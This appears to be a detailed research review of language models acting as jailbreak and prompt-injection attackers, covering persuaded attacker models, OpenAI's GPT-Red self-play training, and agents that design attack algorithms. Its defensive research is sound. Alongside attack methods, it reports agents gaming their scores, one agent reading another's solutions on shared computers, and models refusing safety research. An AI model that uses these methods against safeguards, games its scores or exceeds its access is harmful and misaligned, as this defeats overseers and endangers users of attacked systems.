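In *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak*, Kritz, Robinson and colleagues (2025) at the data company Scale AI wanted to use capable commercial models as attackers instead of the open-weight or uncensored ones in earlier studies. To overcome the attacker's refusal, an experienced red-teamer on the team talked to a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet until it agreed to help. The team wanted the model to cooperate knowingly, without being tricked about the task. They then found that the same conversation, unedited, also worked on most other companies' models, so overcoming those models' refusals took almost no further effort.

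Scale AI's summary of the first version of *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* gives success rates against GPT-4o of 93% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 91% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, compared with 98% for human red-teamers. In a later version of the paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 97.5% against GPT-4o. The newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was harder to attack. OpenAI's o3, the most successful of the models persuaded to attack it, succeeded on 60.5% of requests, which was still below the rate of the best existing attack methods.

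Human experts contributed a great deal to these figures, which are sometimes read as showing that a model can match an expert. Each attacker first chose its own strategy. If that failed, it worked through eight more that experienced red-teamers had written, with up to ten rounds of planning, attacking and reviewing for each. No attacker succeeded in its first round. A high score therefore reflects many attempts and an expert's work in persuading the model to attack and listing strategies for it, as well as the model itself.

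Kritz and colleagues found that reasoning models learned from failed attempts faster than other models, but non-reasoning models could also be strong attackers when given the human-written strategies. A reasoning model may therefore replace some of the expertise an attacker would otherwise need, which matters more to a novice than to a professional. Most of the reasoning models were also newer, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of reasoning from that of other improvements.

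Some models could not be used as attackers. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused at a very high rate, and often went back to refusing just after it had agreed. The version that Anthropic released four months later under the same name agreed to attack. Scale AI first reported that GPT-4o could not act as an attacker with similar prompting, but the later paper lists it among the models that could. OpenAI's o3 also went back to refusing, but mostly after the target had replied, which was too late to stop the attack.

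DeepSeek-R1 failed for another reason, because it took its instructions as a request to carry out the harmful task itself and refused. Yet in Hagendorff and colleagues' experiment, which used different instructions, it succeeded on more requests than any other attacker. When a model is reported as unable to attack, the cause may therefore be the instructions more than the model.

A model's willingness to attack can also weaken its own safeguards. Kritz and colleagues had models attack copies of themselves on 50 requests, and report that over 12 months the success rate rose by 28% for Claude models and by 66% for both Gemini and OpenAI models. Someone who can't get a harmful answer from a model directly might persuade it to act as a red-teamer and attack a copy of itself. This works whenever the model's safeguards against helping with a jailbreak are weaker than its safeguards against giving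 the harmful answer.

### How often later models refuse

*MultiTurnPSB* (Sheoran and Hao, 2026), a study of medical chatbots, provides the most direct measurement of refusal. Each conversation began with one of 466 questions a patient might ask, such as whether bleach is safe on wounds. An attacker model, whose instructions described it as a red-teaming researcher, then sent three follow-up messages to push the target into unsafe advice. As the attacker, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to write the first follow-up in 7.9% of conversations, the second in 32.2% and the third in 53.9%. GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, never refused in 1,398 turns.

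Claude was the better attacker when it cooperated. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also the target, 49.4% of replies to Claude's first follow-up were unsafe, compared with 28.3% for GPT-4o-mini's. GPT-4o-mini did worse as the conversation went on, and only 4.1% of replies to its last message were unsafe. There is no valid figure for Claude at that stage because the software passed the attacker's refusals on to the target as if they were attacks, whereas a person would have noticed the refusal and tried again.

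Sheoran and Hao think that safety training on harmful requests may also make a model refuse to act as an attacker, even if nobody trained it for that case. If so, better refusal training would make a model less useful for attacking other models. The steep rise over three messages fits this idea, since the harmful purpose becomes clearer as the conversation continues, but the result comes from only one model on one kind of task.

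Other researchers met the same refusals and switched to different attackers. *ATTCK-R* (2026) reports that most of the instruction-tuned models tested refused to play the attacker. Llama 3.3 70B sometimes refused outright and sometimes produced a correctly formatted message with no real attack in it. Extensive work on the instructions reduced these empty messages, but not enough to make such models usable at scale, so the study used only attackers from the Qwen3 family. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) uses a small Mistral model as the attacker because it refuses less often than the targets. It ran on a single consumer graphics card. Franco chose unlocked models so that refusals could not affect the results.

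The UK AI Security Institute has related evidence from tests of models as assistants on safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5 frequently refused to help, for example when the research aimed to reduce a model's autonomy. The institute later found almost no refusals from the newer Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. This change shows that a refusal rate measured on one version may not hold for the next, but it doesn't show that the newer models will attack on demand, because safety research is a different request from a jailbreak.

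The purpose given to the model also seems to matter. Sonnet 4.5 refused more than half of the final attack messages in the medical study, but Souly and colleagues used it to invent scenarios and try different approaches to draw bad behaviour out of other models. They chose it because it did this best in early trials. Trying to expose misbehaviour in a simulated office is less obviously harmful than trying to obtain dangerous medical advice, and a developer that wants its models to help with safety testing has to allow some of that probing while preventing attempts to get dangerous advice.

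Classifiers may stop some requests that a model's training would let through. Anthropic's list of what the cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5 should block includes hacking, penetration testing and red-teaming, but it does not mention attacks on another AI system's safeguards. Breaking into a company's network through its AI agent would presumably count as hacking, but a request for a persuasive message that gets a chatbot to discuss poisons might not look like a cybersecurity matter.

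None of these studies measures how often the newest frontier models refuse to write jailbreaks for other systems. The closest figure is for Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025. Developers could easily fill this gap by publishing refusal rates for a standard set of such requests, with and without a claim that the work is authorised.

### What a refusal costs the attacker

A refusal matters less when the attacker has somewhere else to go. In the earlier example based on the capability-gap curve, the frontier model's uplift over an up-to-date open-weight attacker was 8 percentage points (33% against 25%). Suppose that the frontier model refuses a share *r* of the jobs, and that the attacker gives those jobs to an unlocked open-weight model. If refusals are equally common for easy and hard jobs, the remaining uplift is

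(1 − *r*) × (33 − 25) points.

At a refusal rate of 54%, the uplift falls from 8 points to about 4. If the frontier model refused every request, the attacker would still have the 25% that the open-weight model achieves alone. Refusal can remove only the frontier model's advantage, so it protects most when closed models are far ahead of open ones.

Retrying weakens the protection further. If each try had an independent 54% chance of refusal, only 16% of jobs would be refused three times in a row. Real refusals are probably less independent, since a model that has refused a request once will often refuse it again. But Kritz and colleagues' reusable conversation suggests that one good argument could lower the refusal rate across many jobs.

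Unlocking an open-weight model avoids all of this. Panfilov and colleagues report that their unlocked models kept their general abilities. Kritz and colleagues left open-weight models out of their study partly because there is little point in persuading a model that anyone can unlock.

Refusals can also expose an attacker who uses a hosted frontier model. Every request passes through the developer's systems, and a series of refused requests for jailbreaks can get the account banned. An attacker who runs an unlocked model on their own hardware leaves no such record with that model's developer, although the target's developer can still see the attack. A cautious attacker might accept a success rate a few points lower to avoid that exposure.

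Refusals also hinder people who test safeguards with permission. Sheoran and Hao lost most of their late-conversation data on Claude's attacks because of refusals, and warn that safety-trained models may be unreliable testers. Testers outside the developer are then left with the same unlocked open-weight models that criminals use, and may underestimate what a frontier model could do as an attacker.

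## Models trained to carry out prompt injection

A developer can get around a model's refusals by training one of its own models to attack. OpenAI did this with GPT-Red, which it announced in July 2026. The company started from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and trained it mostly to write prompt injections. It then compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers and with the ordinary GPT-5.5. These comparisons help show how much of an attacker's success comes from a frontier model's general ability and how much from special training.

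OpenAI built GPT-Red for defence. A model learns to resist attacks by training on examples, but people can't write enough of them. Wallace and colleagues report that models trained on a small collection quickly overfit, learning to resist those patterns but remaining vulnerable to others. Earlier automated attackers were a poor substitute for people because they often repeated known strategies or produced what OpenAI, in an account of previous research, called "novel but ineffective attacks".

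### How self-play rewards each side

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model towards behaviour that earns a reward. In self-play, two sides train against each other, so each faces a harder opponent as the other improves. GPT-Red earned a reward when its attack achieved a set goal, such as making the defending model leak simulated private data. The defender earned a reward for resisting the attack and completing its user's task, because a defender rewarded only for resisting could learn to refuse everything.

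Each round began with an ordinary task, such as searching the web or fixing some code. GPT-Red received a goal and one place to put its attack. It could test drafts on the defender and use the results to revise them before submitting a final version. Automatic checks rejected any attack that broke the rules, and a rejected attack received no reward.

OpenAI wanted the rules to match what a real outsider could do, so GPT-Red could change only a single tool response (what an agent gets back when it runs a search or opens an email) or a small set of unimportant files. It couldn't change files with special authority, such as a user's standing instructions to the agent. It could usually see the user's latest message and the original content it was replacing.

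In preliminary runs against only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-Red against a varied group of defenders, including models that resisted different kinds of attack. In one early experiment with nine defenders, attacks that broke one model did not always work on the other eight. Wallace and colleagues take this as a sign that the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses.

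Wallace and colleagues call GPT-Red's training the largest published safety run of its kind. GPT-Red got less training on jailbreaks, images and attacks spread over several messages, so its results are better evidence about short text injections than about safeguards in general.

### The contest that supplied the human baseline

For its main comparison, OpenAI used scenarios from a contest that Dziemian and colleagues held in late 2025, in which people competed for $40,000 in prizes by trying to hijack AI agents. The agent used tools such as email or shopping services in 18 of the 41 scenarios, worked on code in 15, and operated a computer through screenshots in 8.

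Contestants could test an attack as often as they liked, reading the agent's response each time, before submitting the attack for judging. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's reply also hid it from the user. The organisers disguised the models' names so that contestants couldn't draw on what they already knew about a particular model. The organisers also asked companies to switch off any filters around the models.

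OpenAI rebuilt the scenarios on its own systems, with GPT-5.1 as the target. In its announcement of the work by Wallace and colleagues, OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for humans.

The 84% result was against GPT-5.1, an easier target than OpenAI's later models. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.1 to put developers' instructions ahead of those from less trusted sources, but had not trained it against GPT-Red or its predecessors. OpenAI later used early versions of GPT-Red to train its production models, starting with either GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.3 (the paper and the announcement differ on which).

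### Prompting, querying and training

Results for the ordinary GPT-5.5 suggest that GPT-Red's advantage came partly from being able to query the target and partly from its special training. When GPT-5.5 had to write one attack without testing it, it did about as well as the humans. When it could query the target and revise its attack, it did significantly better. GPT-Red, which could also query the target, did best.

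The first of these results is perhaps the most relevant to ordinary attackers. A model that anyone could pay to use matched the human average without seeing any of the target's responses, while the contestants could test their attacks first. But the contestants included beginners as well as experts, and a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the contest's results.

Querying helps partly because the attacker can learn from earlier attempts, not just because it gets more tries. In a separate experiment, Wallace and colleagues gave one untrained attacker a fixed number of queries and had it either make independent attempts or see the results of earlier attempts before writing the next. The attacker succeeded more often when it saw earlier results, and this advantage grew with the number of queries.

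Training gave GPT-Red a higher success rate than GPT-5.5 with the same number of queries. GPT-Red also tended to make more queries when it could, so part of its overall lead came from persistence. Someone could reproduce that part without any training by instructing an ordinary model to keep trying.

### What the 13% probably measures

Humans probably broke more than the 13% of scenarios that the announcement's wording suggests. In the contest's results, contestants broke Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model by this measure, in 13 of the 37 scored scenarios (35%). They broke every other model, including GPT-5.1, in a larger share.

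The 13% is probably the average success rate of individual human attacks, unless OpenAI used a much harder selection of scenarios. The paper supports this reading, because it compares average success rates and describes removing the human-written attack from each test case and having a model write a new one. The number is also plausible because 12.8% of the attacks that people submitted for judging succeeded across all 13 models in the contest, although GPT-5.1 was probably harder to break than most.

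On this reading, OpenAI compared GPT-Red's finished attacks with typical human attacks, not with the best that hundreds of people could find. A company worried about many determined attackers would want a comparison with the best human attacks, and that gap would be smaller than 84% to 13%.

Human contestants had unlimited attempts against the target, while GPT-Red, the AI attacker, had a limited number of queries but often learned more from each one. The contest included GPT-5.1 only in its second main wave, so people had less time to study the model and made fewer attempts against it than against any other.

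The need to hide the attack could matter even more. Among the more robust models in the contest, only 24% to 46% of the attacks that triggered the harmful action also passed the check on the agent's reply. If GPT-Red needed only to trigger the action, the humans faced a test two to four times as hard. Even so, quadrupling the humans' 13% success rate would give 52%, still far below GPT-Red's 84%. GPT-Red was very likely the better attacker on these scenarios, but the ratio of 84 to 13 is not a reliable measure of how much better.

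Wallace and colleagues add that the result does not show that GPT-Red is better than human red-teamers in every respect, since people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that it would miss. In these tests, OpenAI also chose the scenario, the goal and often the exact place for the attack, which a criminal would have to work out.

People were also good at finding attacks that worked widely. Dziemian and colleagues found that one contestant's group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An early version of GPT-Red found a class of attack that OpenAI calls novel, but other researchers discovered it at about the same time, and contestants had more success with it than with any other strategy in the contest.

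### Tests on working agents

OpenAI also had GPT-Red attack a version of Codex, its coding agent, running on the small model GPT-5.4 mini. In each of ten tasks that GPT-Red had not seen in training, the attacker had to get the agent to leak data. The attacker could choose which task to work on next and apply what it had learned from earlier ones. OpenAI ran GPT-Red and the ordinary GPT-5.5 three times each, using the same surrounding software.

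GPT-5.5 did about as well as GPT-Red on the easy tasks but stopped making progress on the hard ones, where GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks. Because the two attackers shared a starting model, a target and a set of tools, this is the most direct measurement of what the training added. It suggests that the training helps mainly against harder targets and would add little against a poorly defended agent. However, ten tasks and one small target model are weak evidence for a general rule. If GPT-5.5 refused some of the work, its lower success would partly reflect those refusals rather than a lack of skill.

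The other test targeted an AI agent, built by the company Andon Labs, that runs a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent talks to customers on Slack, sets prices and orders stock. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of the system and a simulation to practise in, then had it attack the live agent. GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals, which were to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to have the agent order something worth at least $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. OpenAI reported the weaknesses, and new safeguards are being tested.

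The vending machine test shows that an attack developed in a simulation can work on a live system even when the attacker only partly knows its underlying model and design. But the simulation closely matched the real agent, and GPT-Red could see which tools the simulated agent used. An outsider would first have to build a good copy of the target. That might be easy for a product assembled from public software and a commercial model, but much harder for a company's private system.

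### Training GPT-5.6 on the attacks

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, a family of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna. This is adversarial training, in which a model is trained on attacks so that it learns to resist them. GPT-Red's attacking ability makes it dangerous but also useful for this training, because a model learns little from attacks it can already resist.

Wallace and colleagues found direct evidence for this in a smaller experiment. They trained copies of a defender against three kinds of attacker: an ordinary model instructed to attack, the same kind of model that could also query the defender, and an attacker that improved through self-play. The defender trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust.

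For GPT-5.6, OpenAI sorted a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, then trained the model on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. It also left some whole datasets out of training, along with every task in which an agent works on code. On these unfamiliar tests, GPT-5.6 resisted up to 89% of the attacks, but only just over 50% on the worst test. Wallace and colleagues present this as good generalisation, which is reasonable given how strong the attacks were.

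GPT-5.6 did much better when OpenAI ran new GPT-Red attacks against it. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-Red's success rate on the contest scenarios fell to 3.77% against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Sol is the largest of the three, so greater capability brought no extra protection here. On direct injections, Sol failed only 0.05% of the time.

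The 84% is a share of scenarios, while the later figures are rates per attempt, so the 84% and the 4% cannot be compared directly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the model, defines the rate as successes divided by total queries to the defender. Every exploratory query GPT-Red makes before it finds a working attack therefore counts as a failure.

If each attempt against Sol had an independent 3.77% chance of success, 25 attempts would break a scenario 62% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because successes tend to cluster in the weaker scenarios. Direct injections succeed in only 0.05% of attempts, so the same calculation gives about a 1% chance of success after 25 attempts, which is strong protection.

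The older tests had stopped being informative. GPT-5.1 resisted 64.9% of a fixed set of attacks delivered through connected services such as email, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them. Yet GPT-Red could break nearly every model OpenAI tried, including GPT-5.5. A perfect score on a fixed test showed only that the model could resist those attacks, and an attacker that adapts could still find others.

GPT-5.6 also resisted every human attack from the 2025 contest when OpenAI replayed them, apart from one that the grader had wrongly counted as a success. This result has the same weakness as the older tests, since people wrote the attacks for earlier models and nobody revised them for GPT-5.6.

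OpenAI reports that the extra robustness did not make GPT-5.6 less capable or more likely to refuse legitimate requests. But the gains did not extend to multi-turn jailbreaks, where Sol did about as well as recent predecessors in the company's tests. This is roughly what one would expect, since GPT-Red was trained less on jailbreaks.

Some of the improvement may have had other causes, because GPT-5.6 also differs from earlier models in many ways besides this training. Other developers also made large gains around the same time. Dziemian and colleagues replayed a selection of successful contest attacks, which worked 45% of the time on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro.

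### Results for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI continued this training with GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect injections, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 99.99% of its direct ones. GPT-Red's success rate on indirect injections therefore fell by a factor of about 18.

The system card also includes a test by Gray Swan, the security company that ran the human contest. Gray Swan used 1,810 selected attacks from later rounds of the contest, held in early 2026. With up to 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% against Astra.

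These figures suggest that GPT-5.6 was less robust than its perfect score on the 2025 attacks implied. People had since invented new attacks, and some worked on GPT-5.6 even though it had resisted all the old ones. More attempts per scenario may also explain part of the difference.

Astra improved much less against the human attacks than against GPT-Red. The success rate in Gray Swan's test fell by a factor of about three, or three and a half when converted to a rate per attempt. Astra may have learned to resist GPT-Red's style in particular, which is the overfitting that OpenAI built GPT-Red to avoid. Or Gray Swan may have selected unusually strong attacks, so the two tests may not be comparable. Gray Swan also tested Astra with its safeguards enabled, which might account for some of Astra's lead over Sol.

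OpenAI has also begun to use the method against jailbreaks. It tested Astra on jailbreaks written by attacker models such as GPT-Red. Half of the jailbreaks came from an attacker that was not used in Astra's training, which makes the test harder to pass by overfitting. OpenAI reports that Astra refused at high rates on these tests and resisted attackers that adapt during a conversation better than earlier models did.

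Gray Swan's test is the closest thing to an outside check on these claims, although OpenAI took part in it and published the result. TechRepublic points out that only independent testing can show how far OpenAI's results carry over to other applications. GPT-Red's published targets are nearly all OpenAI models, so it is unclear how well GPT-Red would do against current Claude or Gemini models.

More evidence from human attackers is coming. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the company Reflection, lists further rounds of the contest in June, July and August 2026. It also describes a three-week public competition, with large prizes, for prompt injections against agents as companies deploy them. Its results would help show how much the protections around a model add to the model's own resistance.

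### What an outside attacker could copy

Outsiders lack most of what made GPT-Red possible. OpenAI had the weights of GPT-5.5, a large computing budget and a group of defending models to practise on. GPT-Red faced no account bans and sometimes had a full record of what the defender did, while companies usually hide their models' raw reasoning from customers. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their tests on the contest scenarios exaggerate a real attacker's chances, because the tests leave out the protections around the model.

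However, an outsider can copy the middle step, in which an ordinary model queries the target and revises its attack. Any paying customer can query a commercial model. For an indirect injection, attackers can practise on an agent they run themselves and then plant the finished text where someone else's agent will read it. GPT-Red followed much the same sequence with the vending machine. Attackers who were banned would lose only the account they practised with.

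An attack that works in rehearsal may still fail when it is used. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same model, many failed the second time. Attacks on the Claude and GPT models worked again in at least half of cases. An attacker who plants one message for one victim might therefore have not much better than even odds, even after a successful rehearsal. This matters less to someone who plants the same message on a thousand web pages, because only some of the attempts need to work.

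OpenAI's comparison did not include an open-weight attacker, so it can't measure GPT-5.5's uplift. The results show that a frontier model can attack about as well as an average contestant, and better with practice. They don't show that the attacker needs a frontier model.

Someone with a smaller budget could also train an open-weight model to attack. Wallace and colleagues cite earlier projects that trained attackers for narrow goals in a few settings, and Gray Swan already offers a trained attacker called Shade, which developers have used to test frontier models. It is unclear how much of GPT-Red's skill a much smaller training run could reproduce. An attacker who can't afford any training might instead use software that an AI agent has designed.

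OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it deploys so that criminals can't use it. But GPT-Red's attacks are only text, and would still be useful if they leaked. OpenAI replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training on several GPT models that GPT-Red had not trained against. The attacks worked up to nearly twice as often on the earlier GPT-5 models as on later ones, so a leak would do the most damage to products that still run on older models.

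Adversarial training is limited as a defence in the same way, because it protects the next model while customers go on using the current one. GPT-5.6 benefited from GPT-Red's attacks, but an agent still running on GPT-5.5 did not, so its owner would have to upgrade or rely on other protections.

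## AI agents that design attack algorithms

GPT-Red and the other attacker models described so far write each attack themselves. An AI agent can instead improve a program that searches for attacks. It edits the program, runs it against a test model, looks at the score and edits it again. This work depends less on persuasion than on programming and running experiments, which developers are training their models to do.

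Researchers call the approach autoresearch, after a project that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. Karpathy's agent repeatedly changed the code for training a small language model and kept the changes that improved the result. The method suits attack research because a computer can score every attempt, so the agent gets frequent feedback without waiting for a person.

### How Claudini tested the idea

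*Claudini*, published in March 2026 and later updated, has the same first author as the capability-gap study. The researchers gave an agent more than 30 published attack methods, their results, and a program for scoring new ones. In each experiment, the agent proposed a method, wrote the code, tested it and used the result to plan the next. The main runs had 100 experiments. Every method got the same fixed amount of computing per attack, so a new one couldn't score better just by searching for longer. The team then tested the methods on examples the agent had not seen, and sometimes on new models.

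One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight safeguard classifier from OpenAI. The test used requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and an attack succeeded if the classifier judged the request safe. In the latest version of the paper, the best agent-designed method succeeded on 80% of requests and the best earlier method on 47.5%. The first version used 40 requests. If the latest version did too, the true gap could range from about 13 to 52 percentage points.

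The other target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, an open-weight model trained to resist prompt injection. The attack had to make it print one harmless word instead of doing what the user asked. The best agent-designed methods succeeded in all 50 test cases, while the best conventionally tuned method succeeded in 82%. The agent had developed its methods without using this model or any prompt injection task, so its improvements to the search for attacks were not specific to one defence.

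In the first version of *Claudini*, the best baseline on Meta-SecAlign scored 56%, compared with 82% in the later version. The agent scored 100% in both, so its lead fell from 44 points to 18 only because the baseline was stronger. On the classifier, the first version reported 40% for the agent and at most 10% for earlier methods, a ratio of at least four to one. In the later version, the agent's lead in points was almost the same, but the ratio was less than two to one.

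### Conventional tuning as a control

Attack programs have numerical settings, and the values their inventors chose may work poorly on a new target. Tuning software tries many combinations and keeps the best. The tuning program used in *Claudini*, Optuna, dates from 2019 and doesn't use a language model. An attacker could use it without an AI agent, so a tuned method represents what an attacker could do without one better than an untuned method does. An agent that only matched the tuned method would save some effort but wouldn't make the attacks any stronger.

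The comparison gave the tuner far more trials, since the researchers tuned 25 methods with 100 trials each, or 2,500 in all, while the agent had 100 experiments. But the agent had a better chance of finding methods that work across models, because it moved between three models during its run while the tuner worked on only one.

The team compared methods by their loss, which measures how far the target is from producing the output the attacker wants (zero is perfect). Averaged over five models, the best untuned method had a loss of 3.23, the best tuned one 2.51, and the best agent-designed one 1.85. Conventional tuning alone therefore achieved slightly more than half of the improvement. On two of the five models, an existing method beat everything the agent had designed, and one was a Llama 2 model that the agent had practised on.

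The researchers report no tuned baseline for GPT-OSS-Safeguard, so tuning alone might have achieved some of the agent's 32.5-point lead there. The 18-point lead on Meta-SecAlign is the better estimate of what the agent added.

A second kind of control restricts what the agent can change. *AutoRISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 improve a program that generates jailbreaks for GPT-4.1. The agent could change only the program's numerical settings in one run, could also add new written templates in another, and could rewrite anything in a third. Over the later rounds, success averaged 46%, 64% and 79% respectively. All three runs used the same model, so the gap of about 33 points between the first and third runs against GPT-4.1 comes from what the agent was allowed to do. A test that asks a model only to adjust or reword existing attacks would not reveal this difference.

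### Recombining known ideas

*Claudini* found no fundamentally new algorithms among those the agents produced. The agents mostly merged ideas from two or more published methods, and most versions differed from an earlier one only in numerical settings. Claude Opus 4.6 and the open-weight Kimi K2.6, working separately, arrived at essentially the same algorithm with different settings. The library of earlier work was evidently important, since performance fell sharply when the agents had to start without it.

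This limits what the agents can do in areas where little is published. It does little to stop others from copying the experiment, because the library consists of public research and the team has released its code, including the new algorithms. Attackers can now use those algorithms without the agents, so future studies will have to include them in the baseline when they measure uplift.

The researchers argue that their results are a lower bound on what research agents can do. Each experiment in their set-up was a complete attack run, whereas a human researcher would also explore half-formed ideas and look into odd failures. A more flexible set-up might well produce more original methods, but nobody has shown that yet.

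The agents also needed supervision. After about 95 experiments on the classifier, Claude stopped finding real improvements and began to game the score, for example by searching for random starting points that happened to score well. The score improved greatly, but the attacks did no better on new requests. Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 found a different way to satisfy the scoring rule without producing a useful attack method, and the researchers told it to stop. In another run, GPT-5.5 noticed that Claude was working on the same computers, read its solutions and tried to build on them. The team had to restart the run from an earlier point.

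An expert can recognise and correct these problems, but a novice might be left with a program that has an excellent score and doesn't work. People also chose the targets, assembled the library and designed the scoring, so the experiment shows that an agent can do much of an attack researcher's work once somebody has set up the problem well.

### Open-weight and closed models as attack researchers

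The updated version of *Claudini* compares four models as researchers. This table gives the loss on new test cases for one target model, Qwen-2.5-7B.

| What improved the attack software | Loss on new cases (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.5, without its shortcut | 2.10 |
| Conventional tuning | 2.45 |
| GLM-5.1 | 3.64 |
| Nothing (best published method, untuned) | 4.02 |

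The difference between Kimi and Claude is too small to show that either is better at designing attacks. Both produced methods that succeeded every time on Meta-SecAlign-70B. On a smaller version of that model, Kimi's best method succeeded in 92% of cases and Claude's in 84%, a difference of four cases out of 50.

On this task, an AI agent outperformed conventional software by 18 points, but Claude, a closed frontier model, did no better than Kimi, an open-weight one. If Anthropic had blocked this use of Claude, an attacker could have switched to Kimi and done just as well. The researchers used Kimi through a $20 subscription, and anyone with enough hardware can run it privately.

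The model's ability still mattered. Only two of the four agents clearly beat conventional tuning software, which needs no AI. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did worse than tuning, and GPT-5.5's small lead was well within the variation between test cases. GPT-5.5 also did worse than Kimi despite being a closed frontier model, so whether a company keeps a model's weights private is a poor guide to how well the model does attack research.

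A comparison of four models on one task is too limited to answer the question. Kimi ran in different agent software from Claude, and even a better researcher could not have beaten the perfect score on Meta-SecAlign-70B. The comparison also leaves out several stronger closed models released since Opus 4.6.

In another experiment the stronger model did help. In *Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), an agent investigated why AI coding assistants take harmful actions. It had to commit to an explanation before each attack, and it kept only explanations that several tests had confirmed. The targets were Claude Code and Codex, running models from the Chinese companies MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek. With one attempt per new case, the agent's attacks worked 47.0% of the time, compared with 32.8% for the strongest rival method.

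But the agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, while the rival methods used Alibaba's Qwen-3.7-Max to generate their attacks. Mao and colleagues therefore repeated part of the experiment with Qwen running the agent and DeepSeek's model as the target. The agent's success rate fell from 86% to 70% on the first benchmark, from 38% to 34% on the second and from 59% to 53% on the third. Using Claude instead of Qwen added about 8 points on average, though only the gap on the first benchmark is clearly larger than chance would produce. With Qwen, the agent only tied with the best rival using the same model on the first benchmark and led by a single point on the third, so much of its original advantage there came from the model rather than the method.

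The two studies' results may differ because their agents did different tasks. In *Claudini*, the agent could recombine working programs and follow a precise numerical score. Mao and colleagues' agent had to read long records of another agent's behaviour and explain what had gone wrong, and a more capable model may have more of an advantage at that. The explanations were also useful for defence, as patches based on them cut the success of the attacks on one benchmark by 41 points.

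### Breaking unfamiliar defences

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on a task closer to the ordinary work of attack researchers, who don't usually start with a tidy library and a ready-made score. The agents were given the code for defences that other researchers had built to protect image classifiers against adversarial examples, which are pictures altered slightly so that the classifier mislabels them. A defence counted as broken if the attack cut the classifier's accuracy to less than half its original level.

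The benchmark has 51 defences taken from real research code and 24 that experts had rewritten as clear teaching exercises. In the first version, from March 2025, the best agent on the real-world defences used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 21% of them, along with 54% of the exercises. The best agent on the exercises used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and broke 75% of them, but only 13% of the real-world defences.

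The final version, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2025, has higher scores. Carlini and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real-world defences and 79% of the exercises, and that their strongest combination of agents broke 37% and 87%. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4, the score on the exercises rose by only four percentage points while the real-world score more than doubled, so a test built only from exercises would have missed most of the progress. Current models would probably do much better, because Opus 4 is several generations old. The project's public log, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, stops even earlier, at Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

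The failures came more from messy code than from strong defences. Claude 3.7 Sonnet couldn't get 20 of the 51 real-world defences running in a form it could attack, and no model in the first version broke any of the 16 that used an outdated software library. General-purpose coding agents of the time broke nothing until Carlini and colleagues built one that divided the job into the steps a human expert would follow. Giving the agent a published paper that explained how to break the defence made no significant difference. A year later, the agents in *Claudini* benefited greatly from earlier research, but they had it as working code.

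Image classifiers are also easier to attack automatically than language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that simple algorithms that need little compute have long broken image defences more reliably than people can, whereas the best attacks on ordinary computer systems still rely on human ingenuity. A high score on AutoAdvExBench would therefore show that a model can do real security research, but not that it can break a chatbot's safeguards.

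### Closed and monitored services

The algorithms in *Claudini* worked on models that the agent had never practised on, but they need white-box access, including the target model's weights. An outsider therefore can't run them directly against Claude or GPT models. *Claudini* argues that the potential for high-risk misuse is limited, both because of this requirement and because the new attacks are not a major jump in strength.

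The results matter more to a company that protects its service with an open-weight classifier, because attackers who know which classifier it uses can download a copy and work on it privately for as long as they like. However, the *Claudini* test didn't include a model behind the classifier, which an attacker would also have to jailbreak. The successful attacks on the classifier were mostly unreadable text, which other monitoring might detect. To use the attacks on Meta-SecAlign in a web page or email, an attacker would have to convert them into ordinary text, and some might no longer work.

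Agents can also do attack research with black-box access, and the results on closed models vary widely. The program developed in *AutoRISE* produced two fixed sets of 200 jailbreaks, one developed against moderately protected models and the other against better-protected ones. The project took about 15 hours and cost $116 in model usage fees. The first set succeeded 87% of the time on GPT-4.1. The second did better than the first on OpenAI's newer models, succeeding 12.2% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 8.5% on GPT-5.2. Those rates are low, but none of the existing collections that Gautam and colleagues tried on these two models exceeded 1.4%.

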